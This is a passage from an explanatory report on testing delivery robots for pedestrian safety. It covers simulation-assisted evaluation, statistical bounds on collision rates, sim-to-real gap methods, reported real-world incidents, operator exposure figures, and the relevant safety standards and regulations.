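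In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed SureSim, a version of this method that gives valid confidence intervals for any number of trials. It applies to robot controllers in general, but they tested it only on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. The table shows their results with 60 paired trials, each on a different object or starting position.

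| Controller and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose network, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose network, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

In the first test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation would not have helped much, because the paired differences limit the precision. In the second test, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations.

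Even with unlimited simulation, the method gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone only if the correlation ρ between real and simulated scores exceeds 0.5. This threshold assumes that the two sets of scores have equal variance, in which case the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores.

The third test is the most relevant to pedestrian safety. Badithela and colleagues had removed the hardest starting position, so the real robot did well almost everywhere, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The same problem would arise with a robot fit for the street, since nearly all its encounters would end safely.

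### What paired trials can't confirm

Suppose a team runs our encounter 100 times both with a real robot and in simulation, and the two agree every time on whether contact occurred. By the zero-failure bound, they could still disagree in about 3% of encounters. That is about 1,300 times the simulated collision rate the trials are meant to confirm, which is 2.3 in 100,000. To lower the bound to 2.3 in 100,000, the team would need about 132,000 paired trials without a disagreement.

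Importance sampling helps with half of this problem, the contacts that the simulator wrongly predicts. The team can draw the 100 paths from the shifted proposal used earlier, where about half of the runs end in contact, and have a dummy follow them. If all 100 outcomes match the simulation, the disagreement rate under the proposal is again below about 3%. Each simulated contact has a weight of at most 1/4,080, so wrongly predicted contacts can add at most 0.7 in 100,000 to the estimated rate. The team could then say with 95% confidence that the real contact rate is at least 1.6 in 100,000, if pedestrians move as the model assumes.

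These trials can't rule out contacts that the simulator misses. A robot might lose track of people in dark clothing who walk straight ahead. The shifted proposal almost never produces a straight walk, so trials with the dummy would rarely test this. Only ordinary encounters would reveal such a fault, and 100 of them would not change the 3% bound.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

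A simulator can also match the real robot's success rate even though its trials fail in different ways. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the stages at which simulated and real trials stop. It takes the share of trials that stopped at each stage, adds up the absolute differences between simulation and reality, and halves the total. If a simulated pavement robot failed only by timing out, in 10% of trials, and the real one failed only by hitting people, also in 10%, their success rates would be equal but this measure would be 10 percentage points.

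The study ran 20 simulated and 20 real trials in each of ten conditions. It counted the simulation as consistent with reality in a condition if the 95% interval for the difference in average score included zero. With 20 trials of each kind, this rule can miss a difference of about 30 percentage points when the result is either success or failure. The rule is even weaker for rare collisions. If neither set of 20 contains a collision, resampling always gives a difference of zero, so the simulator passes even though the real collision rate could be as high as 14%.

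Other researchers try to bound the gap between simulation and reality mathematically and design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) did this for a TurtleBot in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*.

1. Sample the robot's possible states closely enough that every state lies near a sample.
2. For each sample and command, compare the next state in a simple mathematical model with the average of 1,000 runs in the detailed simulator Gazebo.
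3. Fit a function that bounds the difference everywhere, with an allowance for states between the samples and for chance.
4. Design a controller that reaches its goal and avoids obstacles for every error within the bound.

An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator had no randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller hit none, which puts its collision rate from that point below about 0.3%. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it holds with 95.95% confidence and covers only the average path, which can stay clear of an obstacle even when individual runs hit it.

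The published bound also allows a position error of about 11 cm in a step during which the robot can travel at most 1 cm. That is hard to reconcile with a controller that can steer between obstacles, so the figures need rechecking before anyone relies on the guarantee. The obstacles were also stationary. Most importantly, the bound covers the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

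*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a test for the later decision to move a controller from simulation to real use. The test collects data in batches and stops as soon as an upper bound on the controller's expected cost, plus a fixed allowance, falls below a set limit. If the cost is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise, the limit applies to the probability of contact. The team can check the result after every batch because the bound accounts for repeated checks, whereas in the clean-run test described earlier, the team had to fix the number of runs in advance.

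Each candidate controller k has its own error level α_k, which limits the probability of promoting it if it is unsafe. If all the levels add up to 5%, the probability of ever promoting an unsafe controller stays below 5%, however many candidates the team tries. Dividing the 5% this way would also make repeated clean-run tests valid. If the levels started at 2.5% and halved for each new candidate, the first candidate would need about 36,900 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and the fifth would need about 64,600. A single test planned in advance needs about 30,000.

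### Checking a proof's assumptions in a new place

A safety proof may assume that perception errors follow a certain pattern, but the pattern can change on a different street or in a different season. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the assumption against new data.

One method divides the system's states into tiles and uses recorded data to estimate a range for the probability of each perception error in each tile. A verifier then calculates the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow. When the system is moved to a new place, the method uses fresh data from there to calculate how likely the error probabilities are to still lie within the ranges. The result is a two-part statement such as "with 70% confidence the old model applies here, and if it does, the system succeeds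 at least 58% of the time".

Their first test used a simulated agent that moves towards a point whose position it can only estimate.

| Setting | Actual success rate | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted, ten settings | 2.5 to 50.5% | 0 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those settings still fitted the model, and these are the cases where a validator would need the most help. The confidence is also the median over all tiles, so the model may fit worse in up to half of them, and a robot might meet most of its pedestrians there. The guarantee also depends heavily on tile size. Reducing the tile width from 1 to 0.5 raised the proven success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998. The second test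 was a version of the hill-climbing car with a camera, and Peper and colleagues name scaling to larger systems as the main limitation.

A simpler check would suit the runway proof by Lin and colleagues, which assumed that perception errors stay within bounds that held for 99.68% of test images. If the bounds hold equally often at a new airport, about 3 in 1,000 independent images should fall outside them. If 10 did, the validator should stop relying on the proof there, because chance alone would produce 10 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

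### What deployed robots have shown

Fleets already on the street have far more encounters than any trial. Roads & Bridges' *Your Burrito Robot Might Be Mapping the Future of City Sidewalks*, citing Nvidia, reports that the delivery company Serve Robotics has more than 1,000 robots. If each met 200 people a day, the figure assumed earlier, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in less than a day. In principle, that is enough to test a claim of one contact in 10,000 encounters, but it is difficult to count contacts reliably.

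The incidents reported in the press are mostly unlike the collisions that researchers simulate. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A test that counted only contact between the robot and pedestrians would have recorded no failure. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the operator, Starship, said the robot misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. The transport company said that the robot left the scene, while Starship said it moved to a safe spot nearby and waited.

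In March 2026, two robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve said that three sensors had failed simultaneously and that the glass was hard to see. Clean glass can defeat several sensors at once, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk. For three sensors that each miss an object once in 1,000 times, multiplying gives one joint miss in a billion, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In the other crash, a remote operator working for Coco Robotics chose to steer through the shelter, so the system under test has to include the operator.

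A fault can also affect a whole fleet. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco explains that an error made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, which blocked the pavement. Testing one robot at a time would not have revealed this fault.

Some people also report being injured directly by delivery robots. A cyclist in Jersey City says that an Avride robot cut in front of him in October 2025, and he reports a concussion and a broken collarbone (Lee Jung-soo, 2026, in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun). Avride has confirmed an incident but would not discuss details because of the legal proceedings. Its website said that the robot stops at once for unexpected objects and never collides with people. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a company's delivery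 robot repeatedly struck and injured a woman. No court is known to have tested either claim.

### Exposure figures and missing reports

Operators publish large totals for miles and deliveries. CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* reports that, after the shelter crash, Coco said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was their first collision with such a structure. One event in a million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.6 per million miles. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports a broader claim by Serve that it had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. If that means at least 200,000 deliveries, the 3/n rule puts the rate of serious incidents below about 1.5 per 100,000 deliveries. This bound depends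 on how Serve defines "serious" and how much it knows about what happened, and it doesn't cover minor contacts.

These miles are also weak evidence about neural controllers. CBS News reports that Serve's robots routinely drive autonomously but Coco's do not yet. Operators can intervene in both fleets, and neither company's totals separate contacts under autonomous control from those under human control. Both companies give a top speed of 5 mph (2.2 m/s). At the braking rate used in our examples, a robot moving that fast needs 1.7 m to stop, more than twice the distance for our robot at 1.5 m/s.

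Residents' reports give a very different picture, but they have problems too. By 8 December 2025, a petition to pause Chicago's programme had collected over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The city has about 100 robots, and by May 2026 the petition had more than 1,000 reports (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People who dislike the robots are more likely to file a report, nobody has verified the entries, and the number may have grown partly because the shelter crashes made the news. In Santa Monica, which has 50 to 100 robots, the programme's manager told Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that complaints were infrequent. The difference between the cities may come from the robots, the crowds or how easy it is to complain.

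Small pilots can't establish whether robots are safe around pedestrians. Participants in earlier trials reported no significant conflicts with pedestrians, but each city had fewer than ten robots, and some routes had very few people on them (Streetsblog SF, 2022).

Chicago requires operators to report injuries, and two city departments review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ. The petition asks the city to publish its safety data. Even complete injury reports would omit near-collisions, contacts that caused no injury, and cases where people had to step into the road. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that lawsuits and residents who collected reports themselves had revealed the few known problems.

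Reporting is stricter for self-driving cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that all companies have to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, although Tesla had asked the regulator to withhold parts of the company's reports until 2026. At least two of the Tesla crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. That comparison needs the miles driven and a human benchmark. Pavement robots have no such benchmark, because nobody records how often people bump into each other while walking.

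### What standards and law require

Safety standards for robots and cars cover different parts of the problem.

| Standard | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | hazards from personal care robots, such as mobile servants | practical tests, measurements, inspection and examination of software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, for example when a sensor works as designed but misses a person | simulation and physical tests |
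| UL 4600 | safety of autonomous vehicles without a human driver | a safety case, meaning a structured argument supported by evidence of any suitable kind |

None of these three standards exactly fits a delivery robot. ISO 13482 comes closest in speed and size, but its 2014 edition covers robots that help or carry people. ISO 21448 describes the bus-shelter problem well, because a sensor in perfect working order may fail to detect glass, but it applies to road vehicles. A developer can still use methods from the two car standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Under UL 4600, simulation results and proofs can support a safety case if the developer also shows why they apply to the real vehicle. None of the three standards sets a maximum collision probability per encounter.

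In the European Union, a pavement robot generally counts as machinery. The 2006 Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. The regulation requires manufacturers of autonomous machines to consider hazards that arise from the machine's autonomy, and to describe in their technical files how they tested and validated safety functions that depend on sensor data. Manufacturers can include simulations and proofs in the file, but neither guarantees approval.

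The regulation also requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. This could be read to include or exclude a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer may avoid the question by leaving the safety function to a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot. The neural controller would then need no separate assessment under this rule, although its driving would still affect how often the scanner has to stop the robot.

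American cities mostly regulate pavement robots through permits. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) sets out the requirements in Los Angeles. Chicago allows the robots on pavements and crossings under a two-year permit, according to the city's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. The city presented the pilot as a way to evaluate the industry in operation, so much of the safety evidence comes from robots already among pedestrians. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the City Council renews it.
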